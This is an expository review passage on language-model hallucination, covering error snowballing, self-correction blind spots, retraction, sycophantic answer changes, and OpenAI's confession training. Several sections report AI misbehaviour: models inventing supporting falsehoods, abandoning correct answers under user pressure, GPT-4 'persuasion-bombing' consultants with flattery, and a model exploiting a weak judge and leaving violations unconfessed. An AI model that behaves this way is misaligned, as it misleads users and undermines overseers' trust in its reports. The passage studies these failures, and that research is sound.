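Fan and colleagues also asked the models 350 short questions, some about obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist, and some about things they had made up, such as which gallery represents a work that doesn't exist. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to give false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains traces of an obscure real item, enough for a model to guess but not to answer correctly.

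This could also be a problem for search if the model decides when to use it. The model might answer a question about the Harle lighthouse from memory because the lighthouse seems familiar, even though it has the date wrong. The experiment didn't test this, but it suggests that a model's confidence that it can answer is a poor guide to when it should look something up.

### Wrong answers that survive into later turns

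In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. For the research questions, the share that reappeared ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). All seven models in this count worked without search.

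The other references weren't necessarily corrected, since the model may not have needed to cite them again. The repeats also don't fully explain the rise. At least in law, the model playing the user was instructed to ask specific follow-up questions, and specific legal questions may be harder to support with exact citations. The trend was the opposite in programming, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to tasks that narrow from building something to fixing one function.

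An earlier mistake can also make good evidence less effective. This happened with gpt-oss-120b in the experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, though the user's insistence on the old answer may explain part of the effect. The model often abstained instead of repeating the mistake, so the passages may have cast doubt on the old answer without leading the model to the right one.

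## How a first mistake grows into further false claims

A model that carries a wrong reference from one turn into the next is repeating an error. In snowballing, the model makes new false claims to support the old one, as when it invented the wreck of the Adela to support the wrong opening date for the Harle lighthouse. If the model also gets the tower's height wrong, that is probably an independent error, since the height doesn't depend on the date.

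What separates snowballing from an independent second error is cause. An earlier error E contributes to a later false claim F if

P(F | E in the text) > P(F | the truth in the text)

Researchers can test this by running a model twice from the same point, once after "1847" and once after "1874", and counting how often the shipwreck appears.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which named the phenomenon, uses a different test. It counts a false supporting claim as snowballed only if the same model rejects the claim in a new conversation. This excludes false claims that result from a lack of knowledge, and also inventions like the Adela if the model can't identify them as false. A rejection shows only that the model could have avoided the claim, not that the earlier error caused it.

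### A false factor for a prime number

In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no.

Once "not prime" was in the text, no true explanation could follow, because a prime's only factors are 1 and itself. Zhang and colleagues expected this on questions where the model tends to answer before it explains, as with most yes/no questions, and where finding the answer takes many steps. The model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, so if it answers in the first token, it commits to an answer before working through those steps.

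They wrote 500 questions of each of three types:

- **Primes:** Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? The answer is always yes.
- **Senators:** Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer is always no.
- **Flights:** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer is always no.

The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.40% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.67% of GPT-4's. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it then justified the answer. Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session.

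| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: own claim rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: own claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 of 500 | 125 of 339 (37%) | 374 of 500 | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 of 500 | 98 of 153 (64%) | 435 of 500 | 323 of 435 (74%) |
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 396 of 410 (97%) | 442 of 500 | 417 of 442 (94%) |

The published averages are 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (ChatGPT's average uses 68.6% for senators, which doesn't match the count of 98 out of 153.)

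The error rates are a poor measure of general ability because every question in a set has the same right answer. A model that leans towards "no" on primes will get nearly all of them wrong. The rejection rates have a similar weakness. Every claim in the second stage was false, so a model that leans towards "no" when asked about divisibility would reject false factors without doing any division. The flight questions give the strongest evidence, because the prompt contains the full list and the model only has to check whether a flight is on it.

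### What step-by-step prompting changed

Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the models would write out their reasoning before answering. Across all 1,500 questions, ChatGPT's wrong answers fell from 902 to 141 and GPT-4's from 1,251 to 58.

Most of the remaining wrong answers still led to further false claims. ChatGPT rejected its own supporting claims in 123 of its 141 wrong answers, and GPT-4 in 55 of its 58. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that city E had three outgoing flights when it had only two, then listed a third that didn't exist. It rejected that flight when asked about it separately. The prompt greatly reduced first mistakes but did little to stop the models from building on those they still made. Adding randomness to the sampling barely changed either figure.

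These results are dated. Current reasoning models work through a problem before giving a visible answer, so they would probably avoid most of these errors. But no one appears to have published a rerun of the three tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, and the newer evidence comes from other tasks.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that models make further false claims because those claims are consistent with the earlier text. Training teaches a model to write likely continuations, and after "No, 9677 is not prime" the likely continuation is a supposed divisor, even though 9677 is prime. If this explanation is right, replacing the first error with the correct answer should make the false supporting claim much rarer.

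Another explanation is that people usually publish only the finished text, so training data contains few examples of a writer making a mistake, noticing it and taking it back. If this is right, training a model on such examples should make it correct itself far more often.

Two false claims may also appear together simply because the model lacks knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know when a lighthouse opened probably doesn't know who designed it either, so one error need not cause the other. In that case, the model will probably accept the second claim even when shown it alone, and correcting the first should make little difference.

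The consistency and training-data explanations partly overlap, since training determines which continuations are likely. But they have different implications for how easy the problem should be to fix. If the cause is predicting text one token at a time, a few thousand extra training examples shouldn't help much.

### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues ruled out lack of knowledge as a cause of errors by giving the model all the information it needed. The prompt included a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

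A turn was scored as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so the length of the conversation also mattered. Past mistakes had no such effect on models that reasoned before answering.

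The result shows that earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, even though these errors don't support one another the way a false factor supports a false verdict. This effect is broader than snowballing.

Evidence from factual writing suggests the opposite. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. To test whether early errors caused the drop, they put false details in the opening sentence, for example changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue.

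| Share of claims supported | Original opening | Falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false opening had almost no effect on what the model wrote next. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and turns to ones it recalls less reliably. As evidence, they report that accuracy fell more when the model stayed on one topic than when it moved between several.

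Snowballing is probably strongest when the model has to justify its mistake. A model that misjudges whether a number is prime has to explain its answer, and any explanation that supports the answer will be false. In a biography, the model can get a birthday wrong by a year without having to justify it, and the rest of the text can still be true.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent retest. Chakrabarti examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models.

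That is true only in relative terms. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model was more accurate in both cases. The smallest model's ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.35, because 74% can rise only to 100%.

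Neighbouring claims also tend to be about the same subject, so a single gap in the model's knowledge could cause several errors in a row. Chakrabarti partly controls for this by using only answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, but one answer can still cover both familiar and obscure topics.

A further experiment to establish the cause compared the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two diverged sharply, it lowered the probability of the tokens on which they disagreed most unevenly, while keeping the average disagreement the same. When applied only in the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim, this prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The effect is large, but the stronger model helped select the words, so some of its knowledge may have entered the answer. Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what such control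 could achieve, not as a usable method.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct their own errors because they can't or because they don't. The test presents the same error in two ways. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's own reply already reads "The answer is 3", after which the model may continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. Only the apparent author changes. The blind spot is then

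blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of zero means that the model recovers equally well in both cases, and 100% means that it never recovers from the error in its own output. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with a planted mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes by a language model. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open-weight models without reasoning, including their accuracy when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's output.

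| Test | Error in model's output | Error in user's message | Model's output plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%, and "But" and "However" helped less. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own output.

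A single word contains no help with the arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to solve most of these problems. They lacked the habit of going back over their work. Training data may explain why. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "No" and "Hmm" in eight datasets used to fine-tune models. The typical example contained none in the five ordinary datasets. In two large collections of reasoning traces, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

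Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the traces were about maths, yet the model got better at correcting maths errors. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. These results suggest that the failure comes from training data and is not an unavoidable result of predicting one token at a time. Models also learn other habits from reasoning traces, which may explain some of the gain, but Tsui attributes a large share of it to the corrections.

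"Wait" may also work simply because adding a word forces the model to continue. In the 1 + 1 example, the model wrote nothing after the wrong answer because its reply already looked complete. Every problem in the "Wait" experiment contained an error, so the results don't show how often the word turns a right answer into a wrong one. It probably would sometimes, since a line telling the model to reconsider did so many times in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment.

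### What inserted errors leave out

Tsui also collected errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In those cases they could correct the error but hadn't done so when it was their own, so habit explains the failure. The rest are ambiguous, because a model that misses an error both times may not know enough to fix it, or may have overlooked it twice. The 64.5% is therefore not the share of their own mistakes that models could have corrected.

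That is far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found for claims shown alone, but the tasks differ. GPT-4 only had to answer no when asked whether 13 divides 9677, while Tsui's models had to read a whole faulty answer and produce the right one. Breaking an answer into small claims may make its errors much easier to find, but this comparison can't establish that because the models also differed.

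Models can sometimes tell that inserted text isn't theirs, which is a further problem for these tests. Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, put words that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences into its earlier replies. When asked, it identified 9% to 35% of the altered replies as foreign and never wrongly flagged its own. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers forced a model to reply with a random word, it typically said the word was an accident. Neither experiment involved factual errors, but if models treat planted mistakes the same way, that is another reason recovery rates from planted errors, including those inserted into reasoning, may be too high.

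### Conversations about images

In a conversation about a picture, the model has the evidence available at every turn. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, built 4,992 six-turn conversations and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. In the first two turns, a simulated user asks what is in the image. At turn 3, the user asks about a false detail, such as why an animal that isn't there is running. The user refers to that detail as "it" or "they" at turn 4, asks the model to draw an inference from it at turn 5, and tells the model to look closely at the image again at turn 6.

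| Accuracy | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 2% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 57% | 9% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 11% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 69% | 63% | 78% |

Several models performed far worse by turn 5, while Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 performed about as well as they had at the start. Nearly all the models improved sharply at turn 6, when they were told to look at the image again, so they could still use it. Like "Wait", this instruction prompted a check that the models could have made earlier.

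But the false premise comes from the user, so the benchmark doesn't separate snowballing from a tendency to go along with what users say. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the premise correctly in 51% of conversations at turn 3 and 11% at turn 5. So in at least 40% of conversations it was right at turn 3 and wrong at turn 5, and those failures can't have grown from a mistake in its turn 3 reply. The user's later questions, which continue to assume the falsehood, are a more likely cause.

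The questions change from turn to turn, so accuracy at different turns isn't strictly comparable. GPT-5 scored only 39% at turn 2, before any false premise had appeared, and did better at turn 6 than at turn 1.

The same paper proposes a remedy that feeds image information back into the model when it is uncertain and reduces the influence of the earlier conversation when it conflicts with the image. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.50%. At turn 6, simply telling the model to look again resulted in 46.9% accuracy, though on a different question.

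## Whether models recognise and admit their mistakes

When a model is told to look again and fixes its answer, it may have recognised the mistake, or it may just have done better on a second attempt. Recovery can involve four abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake, fixing it, and telling the user. A model can have some of these without the others. For example, it might say that 1847 is the wrong date for the Harle lighthouse but be unable to supply the correct date, 1874. Or it might change the date to 1874 without mentioning its earlier answer.

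### Detecting an error and fixing it

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested detection and correction separately. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For each wrong solution, Li used one prompt to ask the model whether the solution was correct, and another to ask it to check every step and correct any errors. In a further test, Li added a hint, generated by the model itself, about where the mistake was.

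| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |

Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 errors, so at least 28 of its 43 corrections were of errors it hadn't flagged. According to Li, the correction prompt makes the model solve the problem again, and it sometimes gets a different answer without identifying the first one as wrong. GPT-3.5, by contrast, failed to correct at least 92 of the errors it had flagged.

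The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong answers. A model that called every answer wrong would score 100%, so GPT-3.5 may have scored higher than Haiku just because it was more likely to call any answer wrong. Both models are also more than two years old.

Li also argues that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because those errors are "deeper", meaning they come from misreading the problem or from faulty logic rather than slips in calculation. The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek had only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. By the models' own labels, 63% of Haiku's errors were deeper, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's, yet Haiku corrected a slightly larger share of its errors.

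The hints made Haiku and GPT-3.5 worse at correcting errors, probably because many pointed to the wrong step. (Li's abstract says that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.) *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead used a separate detector to mark suspect tokens. A model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors, and one also given the marked tokens still corrected only 19.9%. The rate was similar with the true error locations, so a better detector would have added little.

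### A signal in the token after the answer

To detect its own error, a model needs some signal that can conflict with its answer. Suppose a model gives the answer 1847 a probability of 45% and 1874 a probability of 40%, and always writes the most probable answer. If those probabilities are also its only measure of confidence, the model will rank 1847 first every time it checks.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) call this a first-order system. A second-order system makes a partly independent assessment of the finished answer, which can favour 1874. They compare the difference between the two systems to that between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

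Researchers tested whether Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, assesses its own answers. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer.

In the prompt, a line break follows the answer, and the model processes it as a separate token. At every token, the model computes a large set of numbers called activations. The activations at the line break can depend on the question and the whole answer, but not on the later request to check the answer. So if they contain an assessment of the answer, the model computed it before reaching that request.

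Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. More than four in five of the answers it flagged were wrong. Gemma was much more likely to change a wrong answer if it had flagged it, but hardly more likely to change it to the right one. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had approved, and only about a third of the changes in each group produced the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, which implies that it corrected at least 15% of its initial errors.

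Kumaran and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict Gemma's verdict from its activations at the line break. They scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the token probabilities scored 0.48, its stated confidence 0.74, and the probe 0.96 (or 0.89 in another of the paper's analyses). The activations just after the answer therefore predict well whether Gemma will notice that it is wrong, while the token probabilities predict this about as well as guessing.

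This probe predicts Gemma's opinion of its answer, and that opinion is often wrong. Predicting whether a revision will succeed is harder. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, its activations predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while its stated confidence was close to chance at 0.52. For a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations scored 0.77. This is evidence that the activations contain some information about which errors the models can fix, but Gemma's 0.61 is too low to help much in deciding which answers to revise.

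A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the activations. They first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, after which Gemma could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, brought back about 74% of this ability. Restoring them at the next token brought back none, even though a probe could read the signal there too.

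Removing the line-break signal from an otherwise intact model had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Removing both signals did more damage in the middle layers than removing the last answer token's signal alone. The line break holds enough information for Gemma to detect many of its errors, but Gemma can also detect them without it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, though they didn't test any reasoning models.

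### How rarely models take an answer back

Gemma judged its answers in response to a prompt. Most users don't ask a model to check its answers, so it also matters whether a model will retract a wrong answer unprompted. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this with wrong answers that a model had the knowledge to reject.

The researchers began with questions that often produce errors, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" or "Name a child of Joe Jackson". If a model answered the first with Hillary Clinton, they asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted the original question, for example by saying that she was born in Chicago. They also collected correct answers that the model could confirm in the same way. Finally, they gave the model each question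 followed by the answer it had given earlier and let it continue writing.

| Wrong answers retracted | Birthplace and profession | Children of celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

As with the blind spot that Tsui measured, the model has an ability that it fails to use. When Llama did retract an answer to the first kind of question, the retracted answer was wrong 90% of the time.

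To find out why retractions are rare, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to other trivia questions. They treat a probe's score as a measure of the model's "internal belief" that an answer is correct. Wrong answers that the models did not retract scored high, as right answers did, while those they retracted scored low. So a model can treat Clinton as a correct answer when it names her, yet give a different birthplace when asked where she was born.

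They then tested whether this belief affects what the model does next. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right answers, which gives a direction v. They added a multiple of it to the activations h at the last token of a new answer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the answer as correct, which nearly eliminated retractions. A negative α pushes it the other way, which led all three models to retract more than 70% of their answers.

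The negative push did not make the models better at telling their wrong answers from their right ones. Llama retracted 93% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and professions, but also about 87% of its right ones, judging from the published precision.

Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after it answers. Llama normally stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to these questions, so it had no chance to retract them. Adding the word "is" after the answer forced it to continue and raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about celebrities' children.

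Steering also changes the information the model later draws from its answer. Language models use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention weights set how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors hold the information it passes on. When Yang and Jia copied only the weights from a steered Llama into an unsteered one, it retracted 27% of its wrong answers, hardly more than before. When they copied only the value vectors, it retracted 54%.

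Fine-tuning was more selective than steering. Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". It then retracted 85% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and professions and 90% of those about celebrities' children. But the share of right answers it retracted also rose, from about 3% to 24% on the first set. (Both shares follow from the published precision and recall, because about half of the test answers were wrong.)

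 (Both shares follow from the published precision and recall, because about half of the test answers were wrong.)

Retracting correct answers is a bigger problem for a model that is usually right. If such a model got 800 of 1,000 answers right, at these rates it would retract about 190 of them, along with about 169 of the 200 wrong ones. The fine-tuned model also did worse on questions unlike those it had trained on, so Yang and Jia present the result as a proof of concept.

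### When the user objects

A user who questions an answer can prompt the model to do a check it skipped. The model may then correct itself, abandon a right answer, or defend a wrong one.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment, an early large test of whether models keep their answers when challenged. Ten models answered classification questions from seven tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

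The challenge "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9, although neither contains any evidence about the question.

Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the challenges exposed errors to some extent. Accuracy still fell because most of the first answers were right. GPT-4, for instance, started at 88.4% accuracy and changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. It lost about 9 points from the right answers and could have regained at most 3.5 from the wrong ones.

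Laban and colleagues suspected that models learn to give way when challenged because most challenges in their training data follow a wrong answer. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations in which the right response was to change the answer half the time and keep it otherwise. The best version lost 3.8 points when challenged, compared with 9.5 before fine-tuning. Versions trained on only one task did worse than the original model. A model that never changed its answer would lose no points on this test, but it would also never correct an error.

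Those models are all now obsolete. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a related test on eleven recent closed models, most of them with reasoning turned off. They replayed a question and the model's earlier answer, added one line from a user, and asked the model to answer again. They also ran each replay without the user's line and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway, a control that Laban and colleagues did not use.

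Six of the models also took an arithmetic test that asked whether one of two counters, repeatedly updated by a program, would end above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when it met an objection. It showed numerical working in 15% of its replies without an objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working reached the correct answer. The model reversed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points after a user's contrary opinion and by 65 points after a mild challenge.

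Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in to the user without recalculating. When the user stated a contrary opinion fairly confidently, it changed 98% of its answers in replies that showed no working. It also abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish Haiku's behaviour from Sonnet's corrections.

A written derivation can also make a model less likely to correct an error. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation with one corrupted step and the wrong answer that followed from it. Under the two challenges that stated no opinion, the model was 29 and 41 percentage points less likely to abandon this answer than the same wrong answer given without a derivation. It still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies, and abandoned a sound one in only 6% and 4%. These results come from 21 sets of problems,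 and on new problems a correct derivation no longer clearly made the model less likely to abandon its answer.

Which models change their answers also depends on how the user objects. On moral questions, which Huang and Zhang did not score as right or wrong, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often when the user stated a contrary opinion and 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, susceptibility to contrary opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to mild challenges.

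A user may also argue for a wrong answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the questions in a new session. When it answered correctly, it was shown one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without being told its source. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable, abandoned 17.5%. On average, a one-sentence argument was almost as effective as a ten-sentence one.

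When the prompt said that the model had written the argument itself, every model changed its answer more often, by 7.1 points on average. The experiment ran with reasoning turned off and started only from right answers. Because of that starting point, it measures harm and can't show how often a good argument would correct a wrong answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues intended to separate argument from social pressure, but the experiment doesn't fully do so because the prompt introduces the argument as support for a different choice.

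### Defending the answer with more persuasion

Models can also err in the other direction. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick, in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies when the consultants questioned its suggestions.

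At first, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not retract the recommendation. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to rapport.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. The 72 are probably those who tried to check the model's output. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. Without one, it is hard to tell when GPT-4 was defending an error and when a reasonable view. Walsh also gives no figure for how often the model kept to a wrong recommendation.

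The study does not necessarily contradict the FlipFlop experiment, in which GPT-4 was one of the steadier models and kept about 70% of its wrong answers when challenged. The tasks also differ. In FlipFlop, the model had to choose a label again, whereas the consultants asked it to justify a long analysis, which invites arguments for the analysis's conclusion.

### Confessions

Because of both failures, users can't rely on challenging a model to get it to admit a mistake. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the request for an admission comes from the system rather than the user, and training rewards the model's answer only for honesty.

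OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

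In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but did not get the counts right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. The model would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

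In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train the method at large scale.

Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. This limits how much the method can do about factual errors. When a model labels sentences with invented word counts, its own output contains evidence of the problem, but a model that has learned the wrong date for the Harle lighthouse can honestly report that it answered the question correctly.

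OpenAI says of confessions, "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." The model confesses only after finishing its main answer, and the confession goes to whoever requested it, which may not be the user. A user who has already read a wrong answer and closed the conversation doesn't benefit from a later admission. A developer could request the confession before showing the answer and withhold any answer the model says is wrong, but this would also withhold correct answers when the model confesses to a mistake it didn't make.

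## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Models often give a definite answer when they have nothing to base it on. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

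The same researchers published a revised version of their explanation in Nature: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument runs as follows:

1. After the first stage of training, a model cannot tell some facts from plausible falsehoods.
2. Most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.
3. Developers build and select models to do well on those tests.
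4. Models therefore guess.

### Facts without a pattern

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce errors even if every statement in that text were true.

Their proof uses the model as a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. If there are E plausible falsehoods in all, the classifier labels a statement true when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and false otherwise. Then

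share of false statements in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of the mixture that the classifier mislabels) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with E, and δ is a measure of calibration explained below.

Suppose the question is on which day of the year the Harle lighthouse first shone. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that has never seen the date can do no better than give each day a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date false. The true date makes up half the mixture, so the classifier mislabels 50% of it. With δ at zero, the formula gives the model an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is how often a model that picks a day at random is wrong.

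Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A model can learn to recognise "Greatings" as an error without having seen that particular mistake. It can't recognise a wrong opening date for a lighthouse in the same way, because no pattern connects a lighthouse to the day it opened.

The formula is consistent with a model that makes no errors because it replies "I don't know" to everything, since it includes the term δ. This term is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up. A model that always abstained would put all its probability on a reply that makes up only part of the training text, so δ would be large and the formula would not guarantee any errors. But pretraining penalises such a gap, because the model could predict the text better by closing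 it. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't stop the guessing, because the model learns to abstain only about as often as those replies appear in the text.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model will lack by using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a body of text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays the text never gives. A pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of these further questions. This estimate assumes that the facts are independent of one another and that each can be written in only one way.

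The estimate fits some cases better than others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times. They should also make fairly few errors in book and article references, since web pages, CVs and other papers mention most publications repeatedly, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

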